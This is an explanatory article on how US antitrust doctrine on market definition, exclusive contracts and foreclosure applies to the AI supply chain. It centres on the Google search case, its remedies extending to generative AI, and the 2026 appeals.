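# Antitrust cases in the AI supply chain and what they mean for the governance of frontier AI

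## How antitrust law defines a market and measures foreclosure

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, prohibits agreements, mergers and exclusionary tactics that weaken competition between firms. American antitrust law dates from the Sherman Act of 1890, and judges have developed most of it case by case, in disputes over coal, shoes, cellophane and computer operating systems. Companies and public authorities now invoke the same rules against the firms that build advanced artificial intelligence and their suppliers. Most of these disputes depend on what the market includes and how much of it a contract or merger closes to rivals, an effect lawyers call "foreclosure".

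### From the chip to the user

Building and selling an advanced AI model involves four layers of business: chips, cloud computing, model development and distribution. Nvidia designs the processors on which most developers train and run their models. AMD sells competing chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced chips for all four companies. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with these chips and rent out the processing capacity, or compute. Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, use that compute to train models and answer users' requests. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People reach chatbots through phones, browsers, messaging apps and office software, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta control much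 of this distribution.

Google works at all four layers, and investments link many of the other firms. By May 2026, Microsoft had put roughly $13 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon had committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic, which also takes money and technology from Google. The law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy described these ties in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026) and worried that the laboratories depend on the incumbents they might otherwise displace. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had opened inquiries into such partnerships but had not filed a complaint.

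Competition in the AI supply chain varies by layer, and model development appears competitive. In *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the OECD counts eight developers offering the best combinations of model quality and price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a developer stays in that group for only a few months. But the OECD also warns that preferential partnerships with the leading chip and cloud suppliers may give a handful of companies a decisive advantage.

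### The statutes and the course of a lawsuit

| Provision | What it forbids | Where it matters in the AI supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Agreements that unreasonably restrain trade | Exclusive contracts; pacts between laboratories |
| Sherman Act, section 2 | Gaining or keeping a monopoly by exclusionary conduct, or attempting to gain one | A dominant firm's terms for distributors |
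| Clayton Act, section 3 | Exclusive dealing and tying in goods, where competition may suffer substantially | Sales of chips |
| Clayton Act, section 7 | Mergers and share purchases that may substantially lessen competition | Acquisitions and minority stakes |
| Clayton Act, section 8 | One person serving as director or officer of two competing corporations | Investors' seats on laboratories' boards |
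| EU treaty, Article 101 | Agreements that restrict competition | Much the same ground as section 1 |
| EU treaty, Article 102 | Abuse of a dominant position | Much the same ground as section 2 |

An exclusive dealing contract keeps one party from dealing with the other's rivals. Tying is selling one product only to customers who also take a second. Section 3 of the Clayton Act covers these practices only when they involve goods, such as chips. Cloud capacity, access to a model and a default setting on a phone probably are not goods, so a challenge to exclusive terms for any of them usually falls under the Sherman Act, where the plaintiff has to show more.

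The EU also has the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places fixed duties on large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. To enforce the DMA, the Commission mostly has to show that a gatekeeper broke a listed duty, whereas under the treaty articles it has to define a market and establish an infringement in each case.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, read literally, would outlaw almost every contract, because every contract restrains somebody. Judges therefore apply different rules to different kinds of agreement. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without weighing the effects. Showing that a fixed price was fair is no defence. Most other agreements, including nearly all exclusive contracts between a supplier and a customer, fall under the rule of reason, under which judges weigh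 the harm to competition against the benefits. The choice of rule can decide the case, because a defendant facing the per se rule can argue little except that the agreement never existed or was of another kind.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2001), explained how to weigh harm against justification in *United States v. Microsoft*, the government's case over Microsoft's campaign against rival web browsers. The plaintiff must first show harm to the competitive process, not just to a competitor. The defendant may then offer a justification, such as greater efficiency or a better product, which the plaintiff must either rebut or show to be outweighed by the harm. Evidence of what the defendant's executives intended matters only if it helps a judge predict the effect. The court was applying section 2 but noted that the analysis under section 1 is similar.

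The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can all bring civil cases, and the Justice Department alone can prosecute crimes such as price fixing. Private companies and consumers can sue for an injunction or for three times their damages, but they must also show that they suffered the kind of injury the antitrust laws exist to prevent. A laboratory's loss of customers to a better chatbot is not that kind of injury.

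An American case can end at several stages, and rulings from different stages carry very different weight. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would plausibly amount to a violation, so a plaintiff who survives the motion hasn't yet proved anything. After both sides have exchanged documents and testimony, either may ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if no material fact is in dispute and the law favours that side. Otherwise the case goes to trial, where a judge or jury decides the facts, including the boundaries of the market. The court often decides the remedy, meaning what it orders a losing defendant to do, in a separate proceeding, and the remedy can be much weaker than the finding of liability might suggest.

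### Drawing the boundary

A relevant market is usually narrower than an industry, and it covers a geographic area as well as a list of products. The standard way to define one is the hypothetical monopolist test, which *Market Definition*, a chapter of the Justice Department and FTC's 2023 merger guidelines, describes in detail. An economist might start with paid chatbot subscriptions in the United States and ask whether a firm that was their only present and future seller would profit from a small but lasting price increase, usually 5%, if the terms of everything outside that group stayed the same. If the increase would lose money because too many subscribers would switch to search engines or free tools, or simply cancel, the group is too narrow, and the economist adds the closest substitute and repeats the test. If the increase would be profitable, the group is a market.

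A product can belong to several relevant markets, one inside another. The Justice Department gives the example of food, baked goods, cookies, low-fat cookies and premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies, each of which can be a market. So a defendant does not win by showing that a wider market exists.

Some invented numbers make the test concrete. A thousand people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and each costs $8 a month to serve, which leaves a margin of $12, or 60% of the price. The monthly profit is $12,000. At $21 the margin is $13, and the firm breaks even if it keeps 923 subscribers, since 923 times $13 is almost exactly $12,000. It can therefore afford to lose 77 of them. In general, with the price rise and the margin both written as fractions of the old price:

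critical loss = price rise ÷ (price rise + margin) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60) = 7.7%

The economist then compares this critical loss with a predicted loss, estimated from surveys, past price changes or internal company documents. If 5% of subscribers would leave, profit rises to $12,350 and chatbot subscriptions are a market. If 10% would leave, profit falls to $11,700 and the market must be defined more broadly. Only subscribers who leave the whole group count as lost, because those who switch from one chatbot to another still pay the imaginary monopolist.

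A narrow group of products can therefore be a market even if it faces substantial competition from outside. Suppose the monopolist raises the price of one chatbot alone to $21, and that chatbot loses 100 of its 1,000 subscribers, 30 of whom take up other chatbots in the group at the old margin of $12. The monopolist earns $11,700 from the 900 who stay and $360 from the 30 who switch, for a total of $12,060. It earned $12,000 before, so the increase is profitable even though 70 of the 100 left the group altogether.

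Much of the dispute is about the margin. At a margin of 90%, the critical loss is only 5.3%, and a defendant will argue that a 5% price rise would surely drive away more customers than that. The Justice Department replies that a high margin normally indicates that customers are not very sensitive to price, so the predicted loss should be small too. For AI companies, the costs used to calculate the margin are also uncertain. A laboratory that has already paid for compute it cannot use elsewhere saves less than $8 when a subscriber leaves. If it sells subscriptions below cost to win users, each departure saves it money in the short run, so any price rise is profitable and almost any group of products passes the test.

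The test misleads most seriously when the current price is already a monopoly price. Suppose a subscription would be $12 under competition, but a monopolist has raised it to $20 and stopped there because a further increase would drive away too many customers. An economist who starts from $20 will find that another 5% increase loses money, because at that price many customers will switch even to poor substitutes. The economist will then keep adding substitutes to the market until the monopolist's share looks modest. This error is called the Cellophane Fallacy, after a 1956 Supreme Court decision that placed du Pont's cellophane in a market with other flexible wrapping materials. The remedy is to start from the price that would prevail under more competition, but this is hard because nobody has observed that price. The problem is usually smaller in merger cases, where the question is whether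 the merger will make terms worse than they would otherwise have been.

The arithmetic doesn't work for free products, because a 5% increase on a price of zero is still zero. The 2023 guidelines address this by letting economists consider any worsening of terms, including quality and service. An article in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, points out that the guidelines make this wider question part of the test itself. For a free chatbot, worse terms could mean more advertising, slower answers or a lower message limit. This approach is reasonable, but there is no agreed unit for measuring a 5% drop in the quality of an answer, and without one there is no obvious way to calculate a critical loss.

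Courts had other ways of defining a market before economists offered them this one. *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States*, a 1962 Supreme Court case, concerned a merger between a large shoe manufacturer and a chain of more than 350 shoe shops. The Court listed "practical indicia" of a market within a market. They include whether the product has its own features and uses, whether it requires special factories and specialist sellers, and whether the industry or the public treats it as a separate business. A court can also ask whether the buyers form a separate group, pay different prices and react to price changes. The Court used these indicia to accept men's, women's and children's shoes as three markets. It declined to divide them further by price because it thought putting men's shoes below $8.99 in one market and those above $9.00 in another was unrealistic. It also declined to separate little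 boys' shoes from little girls', partly because the merging firms' shares were low and similar in every such category, so the division would have made no difference.

These indicators need no price data, which makes them useful for free and fast-changing products. They are also easy to apply selectively, because no rule fixes how many must be present or what to do when they conflict. In *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, the economist Shapiro (2024) argued that the 2023 guidelines demote the hypothetical monopolist test and may therefore weaken merger enforcement. The guidelines list the test as one of several tools, alongside the *Brown Shoe* indicators and direct evidence of competition between the merging firms. They state the agencies' policy and do not bind judges, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) points out.

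### From a high share to monopoly power

In the Microsoft case, the market was operating systems for personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. It excluded Apple's Mac OS because switching meant buying a new computer and new software and learning a new system. Windows had more than 95% of that market, and would have had over 80% even with Mac OS included. The D.C. Circuit still declined to infer monopoly power from market share alone, since new entrants can reduce a high share. It found monopoly power because a barrier to entry protected Windows' share. Users wanted the system with the most applications, and developers wrote for the system with the most users, so even a better operating system would have struggled to compete.

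Microsoft replied that the software industry was too dynamic for such structural evidence. The judges answered that competitive threats hold prices down only if they are likely to materialise fairly soon. AI laboratories will probably make the same argument as Microsoft, and at the model layer the facts support it better than they did in Microsoft's case. If a laboratory's place at the frontier lasts only a few months, a plaintiff will need to identify a barrier that outlasts the lead, perhaps privileged access to compute or to users. That may be easier at the chip and cloud layers.

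The court also left browsers outside the market, although Microsoft's conduct was aimed at them. A browser could have become a platform for running applications on any operating system, but in the late 1990s nobody could use one in place of Windows. The court reasoned that a product can be too immature to count as a substitute today and still be a threat that a monopolist may not lawfully suppress, and it rejected Microsoft's argument that this was a contradiction. The same reasoning could cover a chatbot that threatens a search engine, even if the two are in separate markets.

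### Measuring what a contract closes

Exclusive contracts are ordinary in business, and each one shuts rivals out of at least the sales it covers. The leading decision on when they shut rivals out of too much of a market is the Supreme Court's *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co.* (1961). A Florida utility had agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. Shortly before the first delivery, the supplier backed out, arguing that the contract violated antitrust law. Two lower courts agreed, noting that the station would burn about a million tons a year, while all of peninsular Florida had been burning 700,000.

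The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts because it measured the contract against a larger market. A court must first define the product, then identify the area in which the seller operates and to which the buyer can practicably turn for supplies, and then calculate the share of that market which the contract closes to competitors. Some 700 producers, in coalfields from Pennsylvania to Alabama, could have supplied Tampa, and the contract took at most 0.77% of their output. The Court considered the coal's total value, perhaps $128 million, irrelevant.

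Another case from that period shows how much the foreclosed share depends on the market chosen. The case note *Antitrust Law*, in the Michigan Law Review, describes a seller of vitamin concentrates with exclusive contracts covering 80,700 distributors. Those distributors made 61.5% of house-to-house sales, 34.6% of total sales and 8.6% of retail sales. The appeals court thought any of the three figures was sufficient. A judge today would probably not accept the lowest, because the D.C. Circuit put the share usually required under section 1 at roughly 40% or 50%.

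Even a correct foreclosure percentage seldom decides a case alone. The Supreme Court held in *Brown Shoe* that when the share is neither trivial nor close to a monopoly, a court must look at the nature and purpose of the arrangement. It will tolerate less foreclosure from a tie, which forces an unwanted product on the buyer, than from a supply contract that the buyer may have asked for. A contract's duration and ease of exit also matter because they determine how soon a rival can bid for the business. After its supplier backed out, Tampa Electric signed a replacement contract that either side could cancel on 12 months' notice. Such a contract lets rivals compete for the customer almost every year.

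In *Tampa Electric*, the Supreme Court accepted the contract's twenty-year term largely because a utility needs an assured supply of fuel. A laboratory that reserves compute years ahead could make a similar argument. But the Court also stressed that the coal market had no dominant seller, and the supply of advanced AI chips is far more concentrated than that market, which had 700 competing producers.

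Courts also consider whether rivals have other effective routes to customers. Microsoft had exclusive deals with 14 of the 15 largest internet access providers in North America. The trial judge rejected the section 1 claim because Netscape, the rival browser company, could still mail its software on disks or offer it for download. For the section 2 claim, the D.C. Circuit looked at how well those routes worked. The access providers were one of the two efficient channels to users, and the deals helped to keep Netscape below the number of users it needed to attract developers. The court added that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate section 2 even when they foreclose less of the market than the 40% or 50% usually required.

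A contract can cover a larger share of the market than it closes to rivals. Suppose a chatbot maker pays to be the exclusive default on the phones of 50 million out of 100 million users. The contract covers 50% of users. If 10 million of those 50 million would install a rival's app anyway, the contract cuts rivals off from the other 40 million, or 40% of all users. If 25 million of those 40 million would have picked the same chatbot on a phone with no default, the contract has changed the choice of 15 million people, or 15%.

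Defendants prefer the last figure and plaintiffs the first, and the parties in the Google search case disputed much the same gap. The 15% comes closest to the contract's actual effect on users, but it relies on a guess about what would have happened without the contract, which nobody can observe because of the defendant's own conduct. Coverage can also understate the harm. If the 50 million are the heaviest users, or if rivals need a certain scale to improve their product, losing half of the distribution may reduce rivals' chances of competing by more than half.

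All of these figures concern customers, but a contract can also deny rivals an input, in which case foreclosure is measured as a share of supply. In its work on AI infrastructure, the OECD notes that exclusivity could cut firms off from compute or from customers. If a cloud company promises its spare capacity to one laboratory, the relevant share is the portion of usable compute that other laboratories can no longer rent, and a court would ask whether they can get equivalent chips elsewhere in time. If the laboratory promises in return to rent from nobody else, rival cloud companies lose a customer, and the relevant share is that laboratory's part of total demand for compute. One agreement can do both, so a plaintiff has to specify which harm it alleges. If a firm declines to supply a rival without any exclusive contract, the separate and more lenient law on refusals to deal applies.

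### Proving that the conduct made a difference

Microsoft's last defence was a lack of proof that its conduct had preserved its monopoly. The trial judge had found too little evidence that, without that conduct, Netscape's browser and the programming technology Java would already have brought real competition to operating systems. The D.C. Circuit upheld liability anyway, because nobody can reconstruct how a young technology would have developed without a monopolist's interference, and a rule demanding that proof would reward monopolists for excluding rivals early. Under a test the judges themselves described as rather toothless, it was enough that excluding such threats is conduct "reasonably capable of contributing significantly to a defendant's continued monopoly power", and that the browser and Java were plausible threats at the time.

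However, the appeals court adopted this standard for a government case seeking an injunction, and a company that sues for damages must still prove its own injury. The court also asked for clearer evidence of causation before ordering a break-up. The trial judge had ordered one in June 2000, but a year later the appeals court vacated that order and sent the question of remedy to a different judge. A plaintiff who shows only that an exclusive contract threatened a promising rival may therefore win the case but get no remedy beyond limits on future contracts.

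## United States v. Google: search defaults and chatbots

The US government's search case against Google concerns the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and in web browsers. The Justice Department and eleven states sued in October 2020, and 38 other jurisdictions, led by Colorado, brought a parallel suit. After a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained two monopolies in violation of section 2 of the Sherman Act. Chatbots barely featured in that ruling. By the time he decided on remedies in 2025, chatbots had become a possible rival to search engines, and he extended much of his judgment to them without finding that Google had a monopoly in chatbots. Both sides have appealed.

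### The two markets

A general search engine tries to answer any question a user types. It copies pages from across the web into an index, then finds and ranks those that match the query. Judge Mehta found that such engines form a relevant market in the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), he relied on the practical indicators from *Brown Shoe*. He found that only a general engine could answer every kind of query and direct people elsewhere on the web, that the industry treated these engines as a separate product, and that building one took extraordinary amounts of time and capital. He excluded specialised sites such as Expedia because people who used them more also used general search more, so the two were complements rather than substitutes.

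Google's share of American search queries rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and on mobile devices it was nearly 95%. Microsoft's Bing was second with 6%. As in the Microsoft case, the judge relied on both the share and the barriers that protected it: the cost of building a search engine, Google's control over distribution and the strength of its brand.

The other market was text advertising on general search engines, where Google had 88%. The judge had more direct evidence of monopoly power in this market, which he described again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September. Google adjusted its advertising auctions to raise prices, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without considering what rivals charged. It kept the increases small so that advertisers would mistake them for ordinary fluctuation, and hardly any advertisers left. Google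 had therefore already made, at a profit, the kind of price increase that is only supposed in the hypothetical monopolist test.

Generative AI had little effect on these boundaries. No witness at the liability trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. In the 2024 ruling, Judge Mehta accepted that AI might transform search, but he found that it had not replaced the basic ingredients of a search engine and had not, at least yet, materially reduced the need for user data. The government's account of the harm depended on the finding about data. If a language model could produce good search results without years of click records, losing those records would have hurt Google's rivals much less.

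### How defaults closed half the market

Most people search from the bar at the top of a browser or from a box on a phone's home screen. They rarely change the search engine that comes with it, and many don't know they can. Judge Mehta therefore found that the preloaded default was by far the most efficient way to reach users. In 2021 Google paid browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion for these default positions, almost four times all its other search costs combined.

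Apple received the largest share, an estimated $20 billion worldwide in 2022. It first offered Google in its Safari browser under a licence that let it offer other search engines too. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might take its place, Google began sharing advertising revenue with Apple in exchange for being the only default. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be allowed to choose another default and keep its revenue share, and Google refused. Google gave makers of Android phones its app store, the Play Store, free of charge if they also preloaded the Chrome browser and put Google's search box on the home screen. Other contracts gave phone makers and carriers a share of revenue and barred them from preloading rival search services.

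Judge Mehta held that Google's browser contracts with Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, were exclusive in practice, although they did not forbid either company to deal with other search engines. He reasoned that the contracts reserved the default position, which brought in most users, for Google, and he relied on the D.C. Circuit's treatment of similar deals in *Microsoft*. He reasoned similarly that an Android phone maker could decline the revenue-sharing contract, but would give up too much money for any rational company to do so.

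About half of all American queries went through defaults covered by these contracts, and Judge Mehta treated that half as the foreclosed share of the search market. For text advertising, the foreclosed share was 45%. Another 20% of search queries came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves. Chrome also defaults to Google, which left rivals even less room, although the government had not challenged that default as illegal conduct. Judge Mehta measured coverage, as in the earlier chatbot example, and did not subtract the people who would have chosen Google anyway.

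Google has some evidence that coverage overstates the effect. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports two examples from Google's 2026 appeal brief. Windows computers come with a Microsoft browser that defaults to Bing, yet Google handles 80% of the searches made on them. When Mozilla switched Firefox's default to Yahoo in 2014, users began leaving Yahoo almost at once, and Mozilla later returned to Google. These examples show that many people will go to some trouble to use Google. But the Windows figure concerns desktop computers, and the judge found that defaults have a stronger effect on phones. Neither example shows how good a rival might have become with years of access to Google's users.

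That last point was central to the finding of harm. With every search, an engine records which result the user clicked, how long they stayed and whether they came back for another. It uses these records to interpret misspelt queries, decide which pages to index and improve its ranking. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. It trained one ranking signal on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Better results brought Google more users and more advertising revenue, some of which paid for the next round of defaults. The contracts ran for years, and distributors renewed them without seriously considering a rival.

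Judge Mehta also found that the contracts discouraged investment. Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, raised enough money to build its own index and an AI-based ranking model, and could answer 60% of queries itself. It closed within four years of launching its engine, partly because it could not get efficient distribution. Apple could have built a search engine, but the revenue share gave it a reason not to. He counted this as a separate harm, because the payments kept a possible competitor out of the market as well as shutting out existing ones.

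### Why the judge included chatbots

The remedies hearing ran from 22 April to 9 May 2025, and its first witness described generative AI as an emerging competitor to search. Judge Mehta wrote in his September opinion that the proceedings had become as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to generative AI as about competition among search engines.

The evidence on how far chatbots competed with search was mixed. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's searches in the United States had grown by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its results page. Google tracked whether its chatbot, Gemini, was taking queries from search, and a Google witness said it was not to a significant degree. People seldom used chatbots to shop.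 They also seldom used them to reach a particular website, which was the purpose of nearly 12% of Google's queries. The government's lawyer conceded that generative AI was not yet a replacement for search.

Chatbots also depend on search. A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, and it sometimes produces false statements. Developers reduce both problems by "grounding" the model. The chatbot turns a user's question into a search query, retrieves relevant pages and passes them to the model, which bases its answer on them. Poor search results lead to poor answers. OpenAI asked Google to supply search results, and Google declined. OpenAI started building its own index because of quality problems with other suppliers' results. Google sells grounding through its cloud service Vertex AI, but customers receive only information drawn from the search results, not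 the ranked results themselves. Google's Gemini can use some search features that those customers cannot.

A chatbot can therefore take queries from Google while needing an input that Google is unusually well placed to supply. This complicates the argument over whether AI will constrain Google's search monopoly or the monopoly will extend to AI. Cue's testimony supports the first view, since he thought only newcomers could compete for Safari's default, such as OpenAI and Perplexity, which combines search with language models to answer questions. The rise in Google's searches and OpenAI's difficulty in obtaining good search results support the second. All this evidence dates from the spring of 2025 or earlier, when chatbots were still adding shopping and other features of search engines.

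Judge Mehta had two legal grounds for covering generative AI, and they apply to different parts of the judgment. For the ban on exclusive contracts, he could rely on the familiar rule that a court may forbid conduct of the same type as the violation. Google accepted that this rule justified restrictions on how it distributes Gemini and its voice assistant, Google Assistant. Without those restrictions, Google could have signed the same contracts for a different product.

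Requiring Google to share data with AI companies was harder to justify, because most of those companies did not compete in the market it had monopolised. Judge Mehta applied a test from the remedies stage of the Microsoft case. The violation there concerned "middleware", software such as the Netscape browser on which other applications could run, but in 2002 the trial judge also required Microsoft to disclose technical information to makers of server software. She asked whether the newer technology could work in a similar way to middleware and had a reasonable possibility of weakening Microsoft's hold on the market. Judge Mehta had defined a general search engine partly by its capacity to meet a broad range of information needs, and chatbots had that capacity too. They also posed a potential threat to Google's dominance.

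Under this test, a remedy can reach a product outside the monopolised market without proof of a second monopoly, but someone must show that the product might erode the first. The D.C. Circuit had protected browsers in *Microsoft* on similar grounds. At the liability stage, Judge Mehta had refused to treat Branch, a company with search-related technology for phones, as a victim of the contracts, because its own chief executive and documents indicated that its product did not compete with web search.

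The test supports Judge Mehta's aim of helping chatbots challenge Google's search engine better than his aim of preventing Google from becoming dominant in chatbots. Giving chatbots access to data for the first purpose is a remedy for the search monopoly, but he had found no violation in the chatbot business, which he found to be highly competitive. If the appeals court objects to the second aim, it could still uphold the same measures on the basis of the first.

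### What the judgment orders and refuses

The government wanted far more than Google was willing to accept, and the judge took parts of both proposals.

| Measure | The government's request | Judge Mehta's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts | A ban | A ban that includes Gemini and other generative AI products |
| Payments to distributors | A ban on nearly all search-related payments | Payments allowed, with a one-year limit on default commitments |
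| Search index | Sharing with qualified competitors | One snapshot of certain data |
| Data on users' interactions | Sharing with qualified competitors | Sharing of a narrower set |
| Search results and text advertisements | Licences for competitors to use them | Licences for five years on ordinary commercial terms |
| Chrome | Immediate sale | No sale |
| Android | Sale after five years if competition had not recovered | No sale |
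| Screens asking users to choose an engine | Required on Google's products | Not required |
| Notice of certain investments and acquisitions | Required | Not required |
| Length of the judgment | Up to ten years | Six years |

Google had itself proposed much of the ban on exclusive contracts. A few weeks before the hearing, it sent letters to three Android partners waiving terms that limited how they could preload and promote other companies' AI assistants. Under the judgment, a phone maker can install ChatGPT alongside Google Search, or Gemini alongside a rival search engine, without losing access to the Play Store. Google cannot make payment for one product depend on the placement of another. Judge Mehta added the one-year limit to Google's contracts with phone makers and carriers because long terms had helped keep rivals out.

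The data and licences are meant to work together. A new search company can start building its own index from the snapshot and use the interaction data to improve its ranking. Meanwhile, it can show users Google's results under a licence, an arrangement known as syndication. The company may use these results for no more than 40% of its queries in the first year, and the cap then falls each year to prevent the company from simply reselling Google's search engine under its own name. The index data could also make an AI laboratory less dependent on other companies' search results for grounding.

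Only a "qualified competitor" gets these benefits. To qualify, a company must meet data-security standards, submit to regular security and privacy audits, pose no risk to American national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search or search advertising. Judge Mehta added the words "or with" because a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity might compete with search engines without offering one.

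The parties then argued about which AI products the judgment should cover. The government's definition covered any product that used generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed narrower categories that might have missed its future products. Judge Mehta set the definition in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, which accompanied the final judgment. He limited it to products with a principal function of answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. A general chatbot meets that definition, but a program that only generates images presumably does not.

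The judge also agreed with Google that qualified competitors should have to prove their eligibility every year. Google warned that a company might present a plan to compete, collect the data and then abandon the plan. The government called annual certification red tape and preferred to audit companies that aroused suspicion. The judge answered that a company may already have misused Google users' data by the time it is audited. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no difficulty with the annual test.

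Judge Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome, mainly because the link between Google's illegal conduct and its dominance was not clear enough. Chrome's default accounts for a fifth of American searches, and the government's economist estimated that a sale would move about 7% of the market to rivals. But the D.C. Circuit requires clearer proof of causation before a court breaks up a company, and Google's success also owed much to the quality of its search engine and its early investment in mobile search. Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. Over 80% of Chrome's users were outside the United States, while the case concerned American markets. Chrome also relied on Google's engineers and computing systems, and Mehta doubted that a buyer could maintain its quality and security.

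His refusal to ban payments is harder to reconcile with his own findings. He accepted that without a ban, distributors would have reason to stay with Google because it could pay the most. But he feared the effect on companies that relied on the money. Mozilla had said that losing it could put Firefox out of business, and phone makers and carriers predicted higher prices or less innovation. Distributors might also keep Google as the default without payment because their customers preferred it, and then Google would save billions of dollars a year and face no more competition than before. The government's economist thought a ban could move 31% of queries to rivals, but the judge found her assumptions unrealistic.

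Generative AI also influenced this decision. Judge Mehta thought continued payments were more acceptable in 2025 than in 2024 because AI companies had enough capital to compete for distribution. The evidence before him included OpenAI's recent announcement that it had raised $40 billion. That would cover about a year and a half of Google's payments to distributors at the 2021 rate, leaving nothing to train or run models. OpenAI's funding was therefore weak evidence that it could match Google's payments, though the judge may be right that a better product could win a default without matching them. He left room to reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover.

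### The appeals

Google filed its opening brief in the D.C. Circuit (No. 26-5023) on 22 May 2026. According to PPC Land, the brief largely accepted the facts as found by the trial judge, Amit Mehta, but argued that he had applied the wrong law to them. Google says that the "reasonably capable" test from *Microsoft* concerns only whether conduct helped to preserve a monopoly, and that a judge must first decide whether the conduct was exclusionary. Offering a better product also helps a company keep a monopoly, but it is legal. The Department of Justice replies that Judge Mehta did distinguish exclusion from competition on the merits, and found that Google had relied on exclusion.

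The main disagreement is over how to describe the deal with Apple. Google says Apple accepted its offer because Google had the best search engine and earned the most from each query. It argues that a contract excludes rivals only if it takes away a customer's freedom to accept a better offer. The government says a monopolist can also harm competition by leaving its rivals too weak to make a better offer. The government's position fits *Microsoft* better, because Microsoft's deals also left users free to obtain Netscape in other ways. Google still has a reasonable point about the browser contracts, since Apple had its own reasons for wanting Google as the default and sold some placement to Bing and Yahoo.

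By Google's count, Safari and Firefox account for 28% of American queries and the Android contracts for 19%. Slightly more than half pass through channels that nobody has challenged. If the appeals court decides that the browser contracts were lawful, the foreclosed share falls from about 47% to 19%, well below the usual threshold under section 1. The government argues that the finding of liability under section 2 should survive even then, but 19% would be a much weaker basis for the remedies.

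Google also disputes the definition of the search market. It says that only about a fifth of its queries show an intent to buy, that its revenue comes from these, and that it competes for them with Amazon, Booking.com and other specialised sites. The government answers that Google did not make this argument at trial, and that a market is defined by what users regard as substitutes, not by which queries earn money. If Google won this point, the finding that it has a monopoly in search might be overturned, along with the remedies.

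Google argues that generative AI products did not exist at the time of the challenged conduct and belong to a market that the judge himself called highly competitive. The timing argument is only partly convincing, because Google released its first chatbot in February 2023, while the Apple contract it had renewed in 2021 was due to run through 2026. The competition argument poses the harder question of why companies that can already raise large sums need Google's help. The government defends the measures as a way to stop Google from suppressing a threat to its search monopoly, so it does not need to show that the chatbot market lacks competition.

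The government's cross-appeal concerns only the payment ban, not the refusal to order a sale of Chrome. In its brief of 21 October 2026, the Department of Justice argues that Judge Mehta considered the questions in the wrong order. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about du Pont's shares in General Motors, which is separate from the cellophane case. The government reads that decision to mean that a judge must first decide what would restore competition, and may consider hardship to other companies only when choosing between effective remedies. Judge Mehta never decided whether the remedy could be effective without a payment ban. The government adds that delay is dangerous because, while chatbots are still emerging, Google could use its monopoly profits to buy the distribution they need.

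Some evidence still supports Judge Mehta's caution. He cited a study led by the economist Hunt Allcott, which modelled making Bing the default on desktop browsers and predicted a large loss for consumers, because inattentive users who preferred Google would stay with Bing. A prediction about Bing on desktop browsers cannot establish what would happen if phone makers could choose a chatbot, but the government has to explain why consumers should bear that loss in the meantime.

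Outside parties have filed many friend-of-the-court briefs. Google pays Apple, Samsung, Motorola and Mozilla for distribution, and all four have filed briefs. So have Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI, the three companies that Judge Mehta expected to qualify easily for Google's data. Allcott filed one with the economist Matthew Gentzkow. As of 21 October 2026, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument.

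### What a laboratory can pay for

A laboratory does not break the law merely by paying to be the default chatbot on a phone. Even Google may still pay for defaults. Its earlier contracts were illegal because Google had monopoly power and used them to tie up about half of a market for years, which denied rivals the queries they needed to improve.

A plaintiff would have trouble proving all of this against a laboratory today. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of American chatbot use in December 2024, a share close to Google's in search. But Judge Mehta also found in the September opinion that new chatbots reached tens of millions of users within months, that capital was plentiful and that developers kept overtaking one another. As in *Microsoft*, a high share indicates monopoly power only if barriers to entry protect it. The plaintiff would also have to show that conversations with users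 improve a chatbot as much as clicks improve a search engine. Judge Mehta made no such finding, and developers train their models mainly on public web pages. If conversations are that valuable, early default contracts could give one laboratory an advantage like Google's.

The finding about Apple may be the most useful part of the case for such a plaintiff. A phone maker that receives a share of a chatbot's revenue has less reason to develop its own model, so a laboratory's payment could harm competition without displacing any existing rival. The ChatGPT integration on the iPhone, which is the subject of a separate lawsuit, involves a distributor of this kind. The final judgment gives some idea of what a court will tolerate even from a monopolist. Commitments can last no more than a year, and the distributor must be free to choose for each device and to carry a rival without losing payment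 or access to other products. Those limits bind only Google. A laboratory with a small market share could probably sign a longer or more exclusive deal, though it would have to reconsider the terms as its share grew.

### Supervision by a technical committee

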